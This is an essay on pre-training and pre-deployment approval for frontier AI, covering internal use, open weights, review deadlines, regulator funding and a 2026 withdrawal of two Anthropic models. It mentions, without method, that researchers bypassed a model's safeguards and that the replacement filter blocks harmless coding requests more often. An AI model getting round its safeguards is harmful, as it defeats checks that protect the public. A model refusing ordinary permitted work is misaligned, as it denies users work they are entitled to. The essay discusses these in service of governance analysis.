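*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval before training and again before deployment. The process would cover models that developers plan to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a board of officials and independent experts would oversee each one.

Before training, the developer would apply for authorisation with details of the model's design and training data, the timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities at various stages, safety measures, and the security of every site that would hold the model. Training could begin if the regulator verified this information.

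During training, the developer would test saved versions of the model and compare the results with its forecasts. If the model did much better than expected, the regulator could demand stronger security or, in extreme cases, pause the training. To save time, the developer and the regulator would also use this period to write a "certification basis", a list of everything the developer must show before release, and to plan the experiments needed to show it.

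Aviation regulators already work from lists of requirements. One item requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a landing, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 because of its unusual design. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a comparable list for AI would be much harder to complete because nobody can yet name all the requirements or reliably test each one.

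After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would repeat a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones. The regulator would then approve the release, ask for more evidence, or have the developer change the model or the plan for deploying it.

The computing threshold may also become less useful over time. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion weights, did worse on a standard test than a late-2023 model with 7 billion. If dangerous models need less computing power each year, a fixed threshold will miss more of them.

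### Evidence before the model exists

There is no model to test at the first gate, so Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers submit evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, details of their security, and plans for testing. Belfield compares this with the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

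Security is the strongest of these kinds of evidence because officials can inspect a data centre before training starts. They can also read the test plan and check that the developer has reserved enough time to carry it out. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states.

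Forecasts of ability are weaker evidence. Scaling laws relate a model's average prediction error to the computing power and data used in training, and developers can use that error to estimate test scores. However, a new ability may still appear unexpectedly, and AISI's forecasts of cyber ability proved too slow within months.

The first gate can therefore establish whether the developer is ready to train and hold a model as dangerous as the forecast allows, but not whether the model will be safe to release. Suppose Marlow forecasts that Plover, halfway through training, will succeed in 10 to 30 percent of simulated attacks, and it succeeds in 45 percent. The regulator should then require new forecasts, and security that matches the higher figure, before training continues. *Certified Safe* expects developers to forecast honestly because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security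 and forecasting too low can lead to a pause.

### Models used inside the company

An approval required only for public release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. Kwon and Casper describe how internal systems may be able to change a company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A model that helps build its successor can also affect the public even if it is never sold.

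Kwon and Casper compared how EU rules, two state laws and a US Senate bill treated internal use. The table adds two proposals from later in 2026.

| Law or proposal | What covers internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably most models that a company builds into its working systems; risk assessment throughout the model's life | A detailed model report is required only for the market |
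| California's SB 53 | A safety framework covering internal risks, and confidential quarterly summaries | "Extensive" internal use has no definition, and nobody independently verifies the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, plus registration of large developers | Registration identifies companies, not their internal models |
| S. 2938 | Participation in federal testing, with code and weights on request | The ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |
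| Anthropic's framework | Risk reports on internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale | It does not say whether the power to block models extends to internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An emergency power to restrict internal use | The power requires an imminent catastrophic risk |

Some existing laws might apply more broadly than they seem to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. But a broad definition is of little use if officials do not know that a model exists. Under S. 2938, they could demand a model's weights, but only if they knew which company to ask. Requiring a permit before training would solve much of this problem, because officials would learn about the model before anyone could use it.

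The best objection to requiring approval for internal use is that developers have to run a model to study it, so needing permission for every experiment would also slow safety research. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a model does, such as performing work that the company relies on or accessing sensitive systems. They also consider limiting the total computing power a model uses at run time. Officials could verify this more easily, but it might not reflect the danger.

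A workable rule would let Marlow study Plover on an isolated network but require approval before connecting it to the company's working systems. Compared with approval for a public release, this approval would depend less on evidence about protection against anonymous customers and more on evidence about the limits on what Plover could change and how quickly staff could stop it.

### Weights that anyone can download

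Once Marlow publishes Curlew's weights, the regulator can still revoke its approval, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them. Approval to release weights for download therefore cannot depend on filters, account checks or a promise to fix problems later.

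A regulator must also accept less doubt about a model's safety when its release can't be reversed. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings 1 unit of benefit and releasing a dangerous one causes 10 units of harm a month. If Marlow could detect the harm and shut down its service after one month, the regulator could approve the model under the earlier formula when the chance of danger was below about 9 percent. If downloaded copies kept causing harm at the same rate for two years, the loss would be 240 units and the limit would fall to about 0.4 percent.

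The developer would need to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after skilled people have tried to bring them out. *Certified Safe* suggests retraining the model during these tests if its users will be able to retrain it. The regulator should also allow a margin for methods not yet invented, because it cannot withdraw the model when they appear.

Releasing Curlew's weights would let a hospital run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to Marlow, and would let outside researchers study it directly. The regulator could preserve some of these benefits by approving Curlew first as a service and considering the download a year later. Testers could then try the methods that users and attackers had discovered during that year. A year without problems in the filtered service would not be enough to justify approving the download, because the downloaded version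 would have no filters.

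## Delay, staffing and official discretion

Officials would need time for each approval of Curlew, first as a filtered service and perhaps later as a download. If the regulator has too few staff, models either wait in a queue or reach the public without a proper test. Officials also need rules on what evidence justifies stopping a model. In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without publishing any such rules beforehand.

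### How long a review takes

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The White House called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under Senator Warner's July bill, the NSA would receive a model's weights at least 21 days before release.

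According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Even 2,000 hours of testing would occupy 12 or 13 full-time people for four weeks. Measuring what the model could do without its safeguards would take additional time.

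A review also has to leave time to fix problems. After Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it took 18 days for Anthropic to build a better filter and for the government to lift its restrictions. If testers found a similar problem on day 20 of a 30-day review, the developer would have ten days to fix it and have the fix tested, compared with 70 days in a 90-day review.

The drawback of a 90-day review is that a developer may have its next model ready before the review ends. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 only 63 days later. If the regulator has enough testers, it can review both models at once. The public would still get each model 90 days late, but the delay would not grow with each release.

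Adding testers may also help more than giving the same testers more time. Amazon's researchers had found their bypass by 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, although others had already spent thousands of hours looking for one. A review of about six weeks with several independent teams seems a better use of money than a three-month review with one.

### When the deadline passes

A law that sets a review period must also specify what happens if officials do not finish in time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even if the delay was due to a lack of staff or computers. Khan objects that the system "binds least when capacity is thinnest".

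Suppose a regulator has three teams, each assessment takes one team 42 days and the law allows 45. Five developers submit models in the same week. The teams finish three assessments on day 42 and start on the other two models, which reach their deadline three days later. Under OpenAI's rule, the developers of those two models could then release them after only three days of testing. A developer with something to hide might deliberately apply in a busy week or answer questions slowly. Stopping the clock while officials wait for answers would keep slow replies from using up the 45 days.

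The 1938 US drug law let a company sell a new drug if officials missed a 60-day deadline to act on its application. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A less persistent reviewer might have let the deadline pass. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval.

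If a missed deadline meant automatic refusal, the two remaining models would stay off the market until at least day 84. Officials would also have little reason to hurry, and legislators could block every new model by cutting the regulator's budget.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. A single 45-day extension would let the teams finish both assessments with six days to spare. Officials could be required to publish which tests remained and why, and vetted users could get early access in the meantime.

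Officials could miss the second deadline too, so the law would still need a final rule for what happens then. That rule could depend on how easily the developer can reverse the release. A hosted service that had passed its early tests could open to a limited number of customers, while a model whose weights anyone could download would have to wait for a decision.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the budget at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a House draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise much more for fiscal 2027 to 2029.

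| Budget or proposal for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's funding for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law | $20 million |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned work | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million |

IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay 28 people for a year if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Testing one model's safeguards as thoroughly as Fable 5's could occupy almost half of them for a month. Even IFP's $84 million is for the tasks in the administration's 2025 AI plan, which did not include deciding whether each frontier model may be sold.

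Britain started earlier and with more money, announcing £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the national budget. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

Funding alone may not attract enough experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for temporary "tours of duty". IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and senior researchers would need more.

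Developers could pay for the work, just as US drug companies have helped fund drug reviews through application fees since 1992. If developers submitted 20 models a year, a $100 million budget would cost them $5 million per model. The law should set the fee and make it payable whatever the decision, so that the regulator does not have to please the companies that fund it.

A larger budget would not make CAISI more independent of politicians. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The Associated Press (AP) then found that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), also an AP story, describes CAISI as "tiny" and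 says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### Who ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how Amazon's finding led to a shutdown. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

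Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the formal order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement covered giving either model to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

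Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, he said the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to listed organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a further letter on 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models.

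### The evidence and the missing standard

News agencies that saw the first letter described its reasoning differently. Freifeld writes in a Reuters report of 15 June that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could obtain the models. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be accurate if Lutnick named a danger covered by export law but offered no evidence for it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass.

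The bypass does not fully explain the order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards from the start, so a gap in Fable 5's filters revealed little about it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had given access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations that were not on a list approved by officials. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The letter's wording fits concern about who could get the models better than concern about one bypass.

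It is also unclear how much weight the government gave its own tests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from the company's side. If they are accurate, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testing body rated highly.

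No published standard specified what would justify a withdrawal or what Anthropic had to do to end it. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan say that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a goal many security experts consider impossible. The government eventually accepted a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not use his statement as a test.

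Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things. Officials could use such a scale, but should not leave developers to write it alone.

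### The Cato Institute's criticism and the official answer

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londoño (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that the FDA at least has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private, with no public standard and no clear way to appeal. Londoño wants Congress to define the government's powers and limit them to significant risks.

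Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the nearest thing to an official answer in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments, and that an is-informed letter did not need review by other departments. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick to explain the restrictions, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

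Kessler's answer addresses the procedure but does not reveal what the evaluation found. Another of his answers supports Londoño's criticism. Asked how to get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the June order. Axios also cites a source who said Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Given these statements, a developer would reasonably conclude that it needed the government's permission.

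Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not design export powers for publicly available AI that people use over the internet.

### The case against a gate

Delay harms people who would have benefited from the model. While Mythos 5 was offline, security teams could not use it to find flaws, but attackers could still use other tools. The loss is limited to what a new model adds to models already available. Officials can reduce it by giving defenders early access, as they did on 26 June. Early access works well for cybersecurity but poorly for benefits spread over millions of people, such as better medical advice. Developers could help measure the loss by publishing what users gained in the first weeks after earlier releases.

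Officials may also delay to protect themselves. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster could lose their job, while few people will notice that a useful model arrived three months late. Evidence from medicine suggests that regulators err in both directions, since Montazerhodjat and Lo found the FDA's usual standard too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient for prostate cancer drugs. Politicians can also push for speed, and the White House cut its review period by two-thirds before reviewing any models under the order. A regulator that had to publish its estimate of the harm caused by waiting would find it harder to ask for another test out of caution alone.

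A review would hurt new companies more than established ones. Khan compares it to a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. The assessment itself might cost only about $400,000, at IFP's rates for ten assessors working six weeks. But a start-up that spends $10 million a month and has no other product would lose $15 million during a 45-day wait, while Google could keep selling its older models. The regulator could review a company's first model ahead of others and charge no fee for it. It could not exempt small companies, because their models may be just as dangerous. Nobody has measured the effect of a review on new frontier developers, because neither the United States nor Europe has required approval.

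The possibility of political abuse is harder to dismiss. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put the company on a national security blacklist. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. But that was a request, and the order to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties.

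Supporters of pre-deployment approval can reply that all this happened without it, and that a statute could require written reasons and allow an appeal. But an approval requirement would give a hostile administration a decision to make about every new model, not only in emergencies. If the regulator published how long each review took and what it found, outsiders could check whether it treated similar models from favoured and disfavoured companies alike.

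Foreign competitors might gain from American delays. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stops the development of technology will leave the United States behind. A release rule need not stop development, since companies could keep improving a model during its review. It could also apply to Chinese companies selling in the United States, although it could not stop people from downloading weights published abroad. The harm from a delay depends on the size of the American lead. A 45-day review would do little harm if Chinese models were six months behind, but a great deal if they were two weeks behind.

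Governments of smaller countries also worry about losing access to advanced models. On 6 December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of these models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so a British law could make the country lose access to them. "That would be counterproductive," he said, as quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026).

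A developer's threat to stay away is more credible for Britain than for the United States or the EU, because the developer would give up fewer customers. Past experience suggests a delay rather than a permanent loss, though even a few months is a long time in AI. Google opened its chatbot Bard to British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. Britain can also lose access without passing any law. Lutnick's letter, for example, covered every foreign national, including British users.

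*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Reynolds's government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Several leading developers already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so a law requiring only what they do now would give them little reason to leave Britain. A power to refuse a release would give them more reason, and Britain could introduce it more safely together with the EU, whose market developers would find harder to abandon.
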